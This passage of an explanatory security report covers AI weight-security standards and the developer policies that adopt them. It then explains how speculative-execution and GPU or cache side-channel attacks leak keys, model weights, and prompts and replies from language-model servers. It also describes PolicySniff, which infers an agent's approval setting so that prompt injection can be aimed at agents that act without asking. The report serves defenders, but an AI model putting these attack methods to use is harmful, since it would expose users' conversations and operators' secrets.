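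Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest level into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections, shielded racks, encrypted links between accelerators, and physical protection for the cores and memory that handle unencrypted data. Accelerators must be able to deny the host computer access to their memory without relying on the host's software.

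According to Thiergart and colleagues, current chips fall short. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation depends on a TEE in the CPU, and vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. New hardware protections take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to press vendors for them now.

The draft also requires companies to isolate and screen outside data to guard against poisoning, though it states that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Such an attacker could poison the data and attack the hardware in the same operation, so a developer that needs SL5 has to defend against both.

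In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank areas for improvement. On importance, a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage came first, and permission systems for AI agents, a software control, came third. The highest-ranked hardware area was confidential computing, in fourth place, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. None of the six areas rated most cost-effective was a hardware project. The experts apparently value better hardware but see more cost-effective ways to make progress first.

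These documents agree on much, but they are not independent. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the 2024 report and *AI Security Priorities*. Lahav co-founded Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which helped write the confidential inference design described earlier. Irregular also helped design the method behind the 2026 ranking. Gekker and colleagues disclose that it sells assessment and testing services that some of the recommendations would promote. RAND had the paper independently reviewed for this reason. Irregular's financial interest is clearest in the entries on testing and auditing, not those on hardware.

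### What a developer's policy requires

Anthropic, a frontier developer, uses such levels in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its ASL-3 security standard, as Anthropic described it in 2025, required a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights. A May 2025 revision of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers the standard had to protect against. The standard therefore left out most of the attackers against whom RAND introduces confidential computing and side-channel defences.

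The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger security, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons.

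Anthropic recommends SL4 again for models that could automate AI research. At that point, it thinks developers should be able to argue that even teams backed by top-tier states would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. Developers should also be able to restrict malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its plan for this threshold includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers.

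The policy defines these security requirements mainly by who might attack and how much harm they could do, not by technique. It covers hardware attacks by referring to SL4, which includes confidential computing. But RAND designed SL4 to stop states' standard operations, and SL5 to stop their top-priority ones. Thiergart and colleagues name a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary reason to build SL5. Two groups using the same scale thus chose different levels for much the same situation, and advanced side-channel defences are among the differences between those levels.

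### How reliable the capability judgements are

The attacker-based approach depends on estimates of what each attacker can do, and outsiders can check few of those estimates. RAND's scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about familiar digital attacks, such as those on passwords and software bugs, but differed most about side channels and one other vector. They also disagreed more about states than about weaker attackers, so the estimates are least certain for states, the attackers for which hardware matters most under RAND's levels.

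Some experts thought that SL3 would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The disagreement is hard to settle with public evidence, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the operations they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Costs are also misleading, because a state that has already developed an attack can reuse it cheaply.

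A single scale of capability also suits hardware poorly because discovering a flaw may take rare expertise, while exploiting it takes much less once someone has published the method. Sorensen and Khlaaf's attack programs can be under ten lines long, and the two researchers consider amateur programmers capable of the data theft itself. The GPUHammer team consisted of a professor, a doctoral student and an undergraduate. Location may matter more than budget for attacks like these, since being a tenant on the right machine lets a modestly skilled attacker do things that are impossible for a well-funded group elsewhere.

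RAND's scores described feasibility in 2024 and may also be out of date. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable, so a defence that seemed necessary only against states in 2024 may now be worth having against criminals. Even so, asking who might attack is more useful than applying one ranking to everyone, because it makes a defender's assumptions explicit so that others can challenge them.

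### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Can attackers reach the hardware? Those who put software first doubt that many can, because a hardware attack usually requires code on the right machine or a person beside it. Those who put hardware first reply that clouds sell access to shared machines, and that operators have access already. For those who rank by attacker, the answer depends on how a particular provider separates its customers and whom it allows into the building.

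2. How much does a flaw yield? A few leaked bytes are worthless if they come from the wrong place, but a leaked key may unlock a whole model. The size of a leak therefore matters less than whether the attacker can find and use what it contains. Similarly, a flipped bit may do nothing, or it may ruin a model's accuracy.

3. Do the defences hold? Prompt injection has no complete fix, which supports putting software first. But a hardware flaw can last as long as the chip does, and a workaround may slow the machine or fail against a stronger attack. Much depends on whether ECC and confidential computing work as well in practice as their designers intend.

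4. Does the attacker have a cheaper route? Someone who can trick an employee or an AI agent into handing over a secret has little reason to extract it from a processor. This favours fixing common software weaknesses first. RAND warns, however, that a strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. As a developer closes the easier routes, a determined attacker has more reason to try the hardware.

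## Speculative-execution flaws in CPUs

Speculative-execution flaws can let a co-located attacker read the prompts, keys and credentials in a model server's CPU memory. Researchers have used such flaws on Google Cloud to steal a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine. At the rates published so far, an attacker who has located a 32-byte key in memory can copy it in about half a minute or less. Copying a large model would take at least three months and possibly thousands of years.

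### How speculation leaks a secret

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can exploit the guesses a CPU makes while it waits for main memory. The CPU discards the results of a wrong guess, but data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache.

The first variant of Spectre exploits a bounds check, a line of code that makes sure a requested position lies inside a list. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, in *Rain*, describe the usual pattern:

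1. The attacker calls the victim's code many times with valid positions, and the branch predictor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. The attacker requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. Before the check finishes, the CPU assumes that it will pass and reads a byte of the secret.
3. The victim's next instruction uses that byte to choose a location in a second list, and the CPU fetches this location into the cache. Each of the byte's 256 possible values leads to a different location.
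4. The CPU discovers the mistake and discards the results, but the fetched location remains in the cache.
5. The attacker uses timing to find out which of the 256 locations is in the cache, and so learns the byte.

Spectre-v2 exploits indirect branches, which jump to an address computed at run time. The CPU predicts the address from earlier jumps. An attacker can mistrain the predictor so that the victim speculatively jumps to a gadget, a piece of the victim's own code that happens to leak data.

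In both Spectre variants, the victim's code reads data it is allowed to read. Meltdown, which researchers disclosed alongside Spectre in January 2018, works without the victim's code. The attacker's own program requests forbidden data, and the CPU passes the data to later instructions before the permission check stops the request. The original attack let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system.

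L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also from 2018, is a Meltdown-type leak. When a page table entry is marked invalid, the CPU should stop translating the address. Affected Intel chips stop, but still look up the entry's physical address in the L1 data cache and pass any data found there to speculative instructions. A virtual machine controls its own page tables, so it can put any physical address in such an entry. The CPU then skips the second stage of translation, which normally confines the virtual machine to its own memory. The attack works only on data already in the L1 cache. Researchers also used L1TF in 2018 to break Intel's SGX, an early TEE.

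### Reading the kernel from an ordinary program

Intel fixed L1TF in the hardware of later chips. Spectre is harder to remove because processors depend on prediction for their speed. Vendors instead try to stop code in one security domain, such as a user's program, from training predictions for another, such as the kernel. Some chips separate predictions by privilege level, and the operating system can also erase old predictions when it switches between programs. Three recent attacks get past these defences.

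All three let an ordinary program read kernel memory, which matters for machine learning because containers on the same machine share a kernel. Hertogh and colleagues note that standard Linux maps all physical memory into the kernel's address space, so a tenant who can read kernel memory at will may be able to read prompts and credentials from other containers, even if each tenant has its own GPUs.

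In May 2025, *Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi) showed that Intel's branch predictors sometimes record training under the wrong privilege level. The predictor learns the outcome of a branch slightly after the CPU runs it. An attacker can exploit this delay to make the CPU label a prediction trained by a user's program as the kernel's. On up-to-date Linux systems, the exploit worked on six generations of Intel CPUs and leaked 5.6 KiB per second on one of them. A related flaw breaches the boundary between a virtual machine and its hypervisor, but Techzine reports that the researchers mainly demonstrated the attack from a user's program. It also reports that all Intel x86 processors from the ninth generation onwards are vulnerable. Intel has released an update to the processor's microcode, its built-in control code.

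The same month, Wiebing and Giuffrida argued in *Training Solo* that even perfect separation would not be enough, because an attacker can make the kernel mistrain its own branch predictions. Linux lets programs install small filters that the kernel runs to check their requests, and software such as Docker and Chrome uses them widely. An attacker can choose a filter that makes the kernel execute a sequence of branches that sets up the wrong prediction. On Lunar Lake, then Intel's latest generation, the attack leaked kernel memory at 1.7 KB per second.

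Wiebing and Giuffrida also found that, on some Intel chips, ordinary direct branches can train predictions for indirect ones. Intel calls the more serious version of this flaw Indirect Target Selection. An exploit of it read kernel memory at 17 KB per second on tenth- and eleventh-generation chips. After Intel's engineers investigated, the researchers confirmed that the flaw also let a virtual machine read hypervisor memory, at 8.5 KB per second on the tenth generation. *Training Solo*, a summary by the researchers' Amsterdam group, VUSec, lists second- and third-generation Xeon server processors among those affected. The fixes include microcode updates, a new instruction that clears the branch history, and a change to where Linux places indirect branches in memory.

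The third attack, Interrupt Injection, dates from August 2026. The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026) describes how Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT timed a hardware interrupt to arrive just after the processor had cleaned its branch predictor but before the kernel used it, which let them mistrain the predictor again. They tested the attack on AMD's Zen 2 with Linux's default Spectre-v2 defences switched on. Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor, reports a leak rate of 5.47 bytes per second at about 92% accuracy. That is slow, but Aviatrix says it is enough to extract the file in which Linux stores password hashes.

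Some cloud services separate customers even less than containers do. Cloudflare Workers, which runs small programs for many customers, did not originally give each one its own process. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) demonstrated a remote Spectre attack on the service and proposed detecting suspicious programs and moving them into separate processes. In August 2026, The Hacker News quoted researchers who had found that the production version of this defence "was insufficient". Isolating only suspicious programs uses fewer resources than isolating all of them, but it fails if an attack does not look suspicious enough to be detected.

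### Crossing between virtual machines

VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a virtual machine (the guest) attack its host. On many Linux hosts, the hypervisor has one part in the kernel, KVM, and another that runs as an ordinary program, often QEMU. Existing defences stopped a guest from steering predictions in the host's kernel but did not protect QEMU. According to the Linux documentation quoted in *CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025), Linux protected ordinary programs when the CPU switched from one to another. QEMU can run immediately after a guest without such a switch.

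The VMScape paper's abstract, reprinted in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, reports a leak rate of 32 bytes per second from QEMU on AMD's Zen 4, enough to expose disk-encryption keys. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* lists all of AMD's Zen CPUs and older Intel CPUs as affected, while the Linux documentation also includes Intel's Alder Lake and newer generations. The Xen hypervisor avoids the attack because its guests communicate with the host less directly.

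L1TF Reloaded, an attack that Hertogh and colleagues disclosed in August 2025, leaked data from one guest virtual machine to another on a commercial cloud. It used two weaknesses from 2018 that providers believed they had contained.

Clouds with older Intel chips protected against L1TF mainly by clearing the L1 cache at certain points before a guest resumed and by using core scheduling, which stops mutually distrusting virtual machines from running on the same core at once. Neither stopped the hypervisor from running on the attacker's core and loading data into that core's cache. Hertogh and colleagues found code in KVM with a bounds check like the one in the first Spectre variant, but without the later instruction that leaks the byte. Developers had considered such half-gadgets harmless and left many in place.

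The attackers used two virtual CPUs on the same physical core. One repeatedly called the hypervisor and made it speculatively load a chosen piece of the host's memory into the L1 cache. The other used L1TF to read that data from the cache. Core scheduling, which the provider had installed as a defence, ensured that the attackers' two virtual CPUs shared a core.

They still had to find the victim in hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Starting from the host's record of their own virtual machine, they followed addresses from one data structure to the next until they reached the victim's page tables and then its web server. They checked a stolen key by testing whether its two large numbers were prime, because a misread number would almost certainly not be prime.

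On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the web server's complete private key. Successful runs took 14.2 hours on average. Finding the address where the hypervisor's code started reading took about 10.9 of those hours, and copying the key took only 0.4. Heavy activity from other virtual machines made little difference, and all ten runs under those conditions succeeded. The times do not include the manual work of reverse-engineering parts of the cloud's hypervisor.

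Hertogh and colleagues attacked only their own virtual machines, on dedicated servers they had rented. Google and AWS confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software. On AWS, the exploit read some non-sensitive host data but could not read other guests' data, because AWS removes guest memory from the hypervisor's address space.

This result matters to anyone renting an older machine. Among the Intel-based machine types Hertogh and colleagues examined, 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose types and 4 of Google's 20 could run on affected chips. Servers built for recent accelerators generally have newer CPUs, so for a company using such accelerators, L1TF is more likely to expose a supporting service, such as a database or web server, than the machine running the model.

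### A key or a whole model

A 140 GB model (70 billion parameters at 16 bits each) is about 4.4 billion times larger than a 32-byte key, so it takes that many times as long to leak at the same rate. The table shows how long each would take to leak at the published rates, assuming the attacker has already found the data and makes no errors.

| Attack | Boundary crossed | Published rate | 32-byte key | 140 GB of weights |
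|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded | Guest to another guest | About 1 B/s | 32 seconds | 4,400 years |
| Interrupt Injection | Program to kernel | 5.47 B/s | 6 seconds | 810 years |
| VMScape | Guest to host | 32 B/s | 1 second | 139 years |
| Training Solo, using filters | Program to kernel | 1.7 KB/s | 0.02 seconds | 2.6 years |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Program to kernel | 5.6 KiB/s | 0.006 seconds | 283 days |
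| Indirect Target Selection | Guest to host | 8.5 KB/s | 0.004 seconds | 191 days |
| Indirect Target Selection | Program to kernel | 17 KB/s | 0.002 seconds | 95 days |

Real attacks are slower. In L1TF Reloaded, reading the web server's 256-byte key at one byte per second should have taken a little over four minutes, but it took about six times as long. Errors probably explain much of the difference, since an undisclosed Google defence cut the accuracy to about 50% per byte. An attacker can reread a short key until it passes a test. But if half the bytes of a model came out wrong at random, about three-quarters of its 16-bit weights would contain an error, and the attacker would have to read all 140 GB several times.

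A 95-day attack is still possible, since an attacker could spread the work over several visits or divide it among several machines running the same model. But the attacker would need access to the machine for months without its owner installing the fix or replacing the model. The weights would also have to remain in CPU memory, whereas a server that runs its model on GPUs mostly keeps them in GPU memory.

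Small models that run on the CPU are an exception, because their weights stay in its memory. A model with one billion parameters occupies 2 GB at 16 bits each. Leaking that much data would take about 33 hours at 17 KB per second, but still 63 years at L1TF Reloaded's one byte per second.

### What an attacker could take from a model server

In these attacks, researchers stole a web server's key, disk-encryption keys and password hashes, or only showed that they could read protected memory. None took machine learning data. But a model server keeps the same kinds of secret in the same kind of memory, and an exploit that can read any byte of a victim's memory works regardless of what that byte represents. The attacker's main extra task would be to find where a particular serving program stores its data.

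Keys and credentials are the best targets because they are small, stay valid for a long time and give access to much more. An attacker who had a stolen TLS key and could redirect traffic could impersonate the service and collect new prompts. A storage password might let the attacker download the weights at network speed. Someone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the decryption key.

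Prompts are harder to steal than keys but much easier than weights. A prompt of 1,000 English words takes up roughly 6,000 bytes, which would take about three minutes to leak at VMScape's rate and about 100 minutes at L1TF Reloaded's. By then, the server may have finished with the text and reused the memory. Long conversations give the attacker more chances, since each turn puts the whole text back in memory, though perhaps in a different place. Cache timing can also reveal some information about prompts without speculative execution.

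Criminals may not be exploiting these flaws. Intel said it knew of no real-world exploits of such vulnerabilities (*Branch Privilege Injection*, 2025). VUSec acknowledges that many security specialists doubt the threat, because the attacks require rare expertise, leak data slowly and work only on a shared processor. L1TF Reloaded worked on a production cloud with an ordinary customer's access, which answers part of this doubt. The researchers ran it repeatedly over several months, and neither Google's nor AWS's monitoring detected it, so the lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety.

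GPUs generally do not speculate the way CPUs do. A CPU core is designed to finish one or two streams of instructions as fast as possible, so it runs instructions on a prediction instead of waiting. A GPU core has many groups of threads and switches to another group when one has to wait for memory. It therefore has much less need to speculate, which makes a GPU version of Spectre less likely. Every attack described above targets a CPU, but a GPU version cannot be ruled out because vendors disclose little about how their chips work.

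### What the fixes cost

Most of the recent fixes appear to have little effect on performance. Intel says that its update for Branch Privilege Injection keeps standard benchmark results within normal run-to-run variation. For VMScape, Linux erases branch predictions when the CPU passes from a potentially malicious guest to QEMU, and skips this step if QEMU has no work to do. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* gives the typical performance overhead as about 1%.

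Neither figure is specific to machine learning. The fixes should not slow the GPU's arithmetic, because they change only what the CPU does, but a slower CPU can leave the GPU idle. The slowdown will probably be smallest when the GPU runs long calculations, and larger when the CPU is already the bottleneck.

Fully protecting older chips slows them far more than partial protection does. To stop L1TF entirely in software, a provider would have to switch off the hardware that performs the second stage of address translation. Hertogh and colleagues describe the resulting slowdown as so severe that providers choose partial measures instead. Providers can also turn off simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two threads at once, but this reduces performance significantly. The slowdown might be greatest when a model server handles long inputs and large batches, because tokenizing them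 already keeps the CPU busy.

Removing individual gadgets adds little overhead but is unreliable. Google tried to clear KVM of half-gadgets in 2020 and missed the one that Hertogh and colleagues later exploited. Linux developers have since fixed that code, and Google and AWS have installed the patch.

Keeping guest memory out of the hypervisor's reach offers broader protection, and Hertogh and colleagues say it reduces performance only slightly. It stopped their attack on AWS before AWS knew about the attack, and Google has since adopted a related method on its affected machines. It does not protect the host's own data or containers that share a kernel inside one virtual machine. A model owner cannot install it on a rented server, but can ask whether the provider uses it, or pay for a whole server so that no other customer's code runs on the CPU.

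## Reading prompts and outputs through shared hardware

A spy program running on the same personal computer as a small language model can recover much of a user's conversation with it. In the best published results, a program with no special privileges reproduced the model's replies almost word for word. Large models in data centres are probably much harder targets, because their servers process many users' requests together and seldom run outsiders' programs on the same GPU. However, these attacks have hardly been tested under such conditions.

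### Text left behind in GPU memory

LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), which Sorensen and Khlaaf disclosed in January 2024, exploits local memory, a small, fast region of GPU memory where a program keeps data it is about to reuse. Each block of cores has its own local memory. Affected GPUs did not clear local memory between kernels, so the next program could read the contents.

The researchers tested the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which has 84 blocks of cores with 64 KB of local memory each. A single run of the attacker's kernel could therefore capture about 5.5 MB. The attack leaked about 181 MB in total over one query to a model with 7 billion parameters.

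Most of the leaked data was fragments of weights and intermediate values, which the attacker used to work out the text. Each pass through the model leaked about 80 MB of weights, enough to recognise which public model the victim was running. The attacker then waited for the model's last layer, which multiplies a 128 MB matrix of weights by a vector of about 4 KB. The vector fitted into local memory, so the attacker could steal all of it. The attacker could download the matrix with the rest of the public model, repeat the multiplication and obtain the victim's next token.

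The recovered replies had some repeated and missing words, and some wrong but related ones, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned Google and Amazon. The method recovered replies, not prompts, and would not work on a model whose weights were secret. Sorensen and Khlaaf also replaced one of the kernels in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, with a more conventional version they wrote. They say a more complicated calculation would have worked with the original kernel, but they did not demonstrate this.

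The researchers found the leak on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it on some GPUs designed by Imagination. Arm said that its GPUs, like NVIDIA's, were not affected, and tests on an Intel GPU found no leak. Imagination released a fix in December 2023. Apple's and Qualcomm's early fixes covered only some devices.

AMD's fix may still leave some servers exposed. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. According to Eviden's *Vulnerability in AMD (GPU Kernel)* (2025), a notice from a server manufacturer, AMD planned for the mode to clear local memory too and to be off by default. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin on a related flaw, says that the company began releasing the mode in May 2024 and that an administrator must switch it on. AMD expects the mode to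 slow down GPUs shared by several programs, and to slow them more as the number of programs grows. Administrators who share GPUs to save money therefore have a reason to leave it off.

The timing of the clearing also matters. Some AMD drivers already cleared local memory, but they did so in a separate kernel. An attacker's kernel could run between the victim's program and the clearing kernel and copy the data.

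### How a cache reveals a word

Later attacks infer text from the victim's use of the cache, without reading any leftover data. A language model begins by looking up each token in an embedding table, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each token's ID is its row number, so an attacker who can tell which row the processor has just loaded into its cache can identify the token.

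This lookup exposes both the prompt and the reply, because the model looks up each token in the prompt and then each token of its reply to generate the next one. Fast versions of AES, a standard encryption method, had a similar problem because they used lookup tables, and the pattern of lookups could reveal the key.

Attackers have two main ways to detect a lookup:

- Flush+Reload requires the attacker and victim to share some physical memory, such as a file that both have open. The attacker removes a piece of it from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read again. A fast read means that the victim used that piece in the meantime.
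- Prime+Probe does not require shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache and checks what the victim pushes out. This is less precise, because many memory addresses compete for the same part of the cache, known as a cache set.

### Attacks on models that people run themselves

People often run models on their own computers to keep sensitive text away from cloud companies. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that another program on the computer can still infer what the user and the model write. Most local software maps the model file into memory instead of making a private copy. If a spy program opens the same file, the operating system gives both programs the same physical memory, and the spy program can use Flush+Reload on the embedding table. The attack requires the table lookup to run on the CPU, which is the default in most local software, but the rest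 of the model can run on a GPU.

The readings contain false tokens and miss real ones. A model generates tokens at a steady pace, so a reading at an odd moment is probably false, and a long gap probably means a missed token. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to use this timing to correct the recovered replies. Prompts are harder to recover because the victim's model processes their tokens together, which scrambles the order of the readings. The researchers trained a second model to rearrange the words, using the recovered reply as a guide.

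The tests covered five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Measured character by character, the recovered replies were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. For long prompts averaging 180 to 209 tokens, similarity was only 32% to 34%.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless counted at least 96% of the long prompts as successes, because they judged success by similarity of meaning. This test is generous, since 95.8% of the reconstructions still passed when they ignored the cache readings for the prompt and guessed it from the reply alone. The readings mattered more for the exact wording, raising character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%. An attacker may therefore need only the reply to learn the topic of a prompt, but needs accurate readings to recover a name or a password.

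The attack worked on all ten local programs the researchers tried when the model ran on a CPU, and on nine of them when the model used a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which performed the table lookup on the GPU, where a CPU cache attack cannot observe it.

*Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) avoided this obstacle by attacking the detokenizer, which uses another table to turn the model's output numbers back into text. The detokenizer normally runs on the CPU, even if the whole model is on a GPU. The attack recovers only replies, since prompts do not pass through the detokenizer.

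The attacker's program shares the library code that performs the detokenizer's table lookups, but not the table itself. Weiss and colleagues used Flush+Reload on this code to detect when a lookup was about to happen, then Prime+Probe to find roughly where in the table it fell. This second step requires the attacker to run on the same physical core as the victim, through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), because each core has its own L1 cache.

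The L1 cache has only 64 sets, and the two models tested had vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each set therefore corresponds to an average of 500 tokens in one model and 2,000 in the other. A program that tried to identify tokens one at a time was right less than 1% of the time. But few sensible sentences fit a whole series of readings, so a language model can often find a likely sentence.

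The attacker first has to learn which readings go with which tokens by sending prompts to the victim's model and recording its activity as it replies. This took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts and roughly three hours with about 7,650 ordinary prompts, which would look less suspicious. The attacker must repeat this whenever the model's server program restarts.

On general conversations, a language model judge rated 84% to 87% of the reconstructions of complete Phi-3-mini replies as equivalent in meaning to the originals. For Llama-3, which has a larger vocabulary, it rated 57% to 75% as equivalent. These numbers probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because the researchers recorded activity for individual tokens and matched the recordings to existing texts instead of monitoring live conversations. The judge was also lenient, accepting a sentence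 about "cyanobacteria and fungi" in place of one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

The attack was less successful in a live test on OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents locally, where the judge accepted 30% of the recovered openings, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test. On a newer Intel processor, the attack succeeded on 38% of openings from Phi-3-mini and 32% from Llama-3. At these rates, an attacker monitoring an agent all day could still learn a good deal, but could not rely on any particular recovered sentence being correct.

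Moving the embedding lookup to a GPU does not help if the GPU shares a cache with the CPU. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SLAC*, attacked Apple's M1, whose CPU and GPU share a system-level cache. An ordinary program on the CPU can use Prime+Probe on this cache to detect the GPU's table lookups. The researchers expect the attack to work on some related Apple chips after adjustment, but say that the M3 is harder to attack because it manages GPU memory differently.

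The tests used two very small models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (0.35 billion). To infer what a prompt was about, the attacker compared the readings with a fixed list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock tickers. An attacker using only the CPU chose the right entry 76% to 81% of the time. Using the GPU to prepare the cache faster raised this to between 91% and 94.8%. The attacker also recovered 71% to 85% of the tokens in the models' replies using the CPU alone, and up to 88.9% with the GPU's help.

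Keyword recovery would probably be less accurate on long prompts. For TinyLlama, the attack sorts cache sets into 128 groups, and a keyword remains a candidate if the prompt used every group its tokens belong to. If a prompt contained 200 different tokens, each equally likely to belong to any group, it would use about 79% of the groups. A three-token disease name would then match by chance about half the time.

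The table compares the three cache attacks. The accuracy figures measure different things, so they do not show which attack is best.

| Step that leaks | What attacker and victim share | Models tested | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lookup on a CPU | Model file and CPU cache | 3 to 10 billion parameters | Replies 94.8% similar by character; prompts 82.7% |
| Detokenizer on a CPU | Library code and a physical core | Phi-3-mini and Llama-3 | 57% to 87% of full replies in general conversation judged equivalent |
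| Embedding lookup on an Apple M1 GPU | System-level cache | 0.35 and 1.1 billion parameters | 71% to 89% of reply tokens; 76% to 95% of keywords from a fixed list |

All three attacks require the victim to run the attacker's program, perhaps hidden in a useful app. On many desktop systems, such a program could read the user's saved conversations from disk. Cache attacks are more useful where a sandbox or a separate user account prevents this, or where the software does not save conversations.

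### Inferring how an agent is configured

An attacker may also want to know whether an agent has instructions to ask the user before taking a consequential action. Someone planning a prompt injection would prefer an agent that acts without asking.

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) inferred this setting using another program on the same GPU. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Such a model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. The software in the experiment ran each selected expert separately, so the choice of experts affected how long a request took.

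The approval instruction influences which experts the model selects for the text that follows it, even if the GPU has already processed the instruction and stored the results in the KV cache. The attacker's program takes turns with the victim on the GPU and repeatedly times a small calculation of its own. The attacker uses delays in that calculation to work out how long the victim's request took, then compares this with earlier recordings of the same task under each setting.

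On tasks where the user had not approved the action, the attacker identified the setting with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 88.8% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either setting, so keeping the agent's decisions private would not have hidden its instructions.

But Fu and colleagues gave the attacker considerable advantages. They assumed that the attacker knew both possible settings, the exact task and the order of requests, and could run the same model on the same GPU beforehand. Requests arrived one at a time, and no third customer used that part of the GPU. The measurements slowed the victim's typical request from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. When the attacker measured less often, requests took 3.8 seconds but accuracy fell to 62.5%. The researchers did not test whether knowing the setting makes a prompt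 injection more likely to succeed.

### Whether the attacks would work in a data centre

Size alone would not protect a large model from the cache attacks. The attacks depend on the size of the vocabulary, not the number of parameters, and a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can have the same vocabulary as one with 8 billion. Larger models also often take longer per token, which could give the attacker more time to measure.

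Batching is a greater obstacle. A data-centre server usually generates the next token for many conversations in one step. With 50 active conversations, an attacker would detect up to 50 lookups close together and have to work out which token belonged to which conversation. The cache attacks on replies rely on context to resolve uncertain readings, and mixing conversations would make that context much harder to use. The timing attack on agents would have a similar problem, because it would measure how long the whole batch took. The published experiments followed one conversation or request at a time, so they do not show how much text an attacker could recover from a batch.

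Batching would interfere with LeftoverLocals too, because the attack relied on the last layer's input fitting into local memory. On the AMD card, sixteen 4 KB inputs would fill the local memory of one block of cores.

The attacker also needs to share the right hardware. LeftoverLocals and PolicySniff require access to the victim's GPU, and sharing a GPU is uncommon when the model is large enough to fill one or more of them. Customers with private GPUs may still share a CPU, but Gao and colleagues' attack fails if the embedding lookup happens on a separate GPU with its own cache. The detokenizer is a more plausible target because it usually stays on the CPU. But an attacker would have to reach the same physical core, and some clouds use core scheduling to prevent different customers' virtual machines from sharing one. Containers may have weaker separation.

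The choice of serving software may also affect how easily an attacker can detect which experts a model uses. Fu and colleagues examined vLLM, a widely used serving program that combines the work of several experts into a fixed sequence of kernels. It launched the same 216 kernels in all 360 token-generation steps they recorded. This suggests that the choice of experts would be harder to detect, but their attack had measured how the model processed the prompt, not how it generated the reply, so they did not establish that vLLM is safe.

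The results apply more directly to small models on shared machines, such as a university server or a company team's workstation. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed LeftoverLocals between containers on Linux servers with several users. Cloud customers who rent part of a GPU are an intermediate case. Their models may be small and have few users at once, but the provider may use hardware partitions to separate customers from each other.

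### Defences and their costs

The most reliable defence is to keep untrusted programs off the hardware that processes sensitive text. This can mean paying for a whole server, or at least a whole GPU. MIG partitions are cheaper and stopped the timing attack on agents, since a program in a neighbouring partition detected no activity. However, *PAGE404* shows that information can still leak between partitions through shared counters.

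Local software could stop sharing the model file by loading a private copy. Gao and colleagues found that this made llama.cpp about 17% slower to load a model and used nearly 32% more memory when two or more copies of the program ran at once. The private copies may still end up shared, because some operating systems merge identical pages of memory. The researchers prefer a permission system that controls which programs may share the file's memory, but local model software does not yet have one.

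Turning off SMT would stop the attack on the detokenizer by preventing another program from sharing the victim's core. Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%, which is a lot for a personal computer that can already barely run a model. Restarting the model or rearranging the detokenizer's table would force the attacker to learn the layout again, but relearning it may take only six minutes. If the model restarted every hour, the attacker would lose about a tenth of the listening time.

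Reserving part of the cache for the model would help against several of these attacks. Intel supports this on its Xeon server processors, but usually not on the consumer chips where people run local models. For Apple's shared cache, Xu and colleagues call for a hardware redesign, which would not protect existing M1 machines.

In principle, software could hide embedding lookups by reading every row of the table for each token. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits per number, it would read about 1 GB per token. The delay might be acceptable on a fast GPU, but this would slow down many personal computers.

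Software could also do the same amount of work for every request, so that timing would not reveal which experts the model selected. Fu and colleagues tested this by replaying expert selections on a programmable chip. The attacker's accuracy fell to near chance, but the chip was active for more than twice as many cycles.

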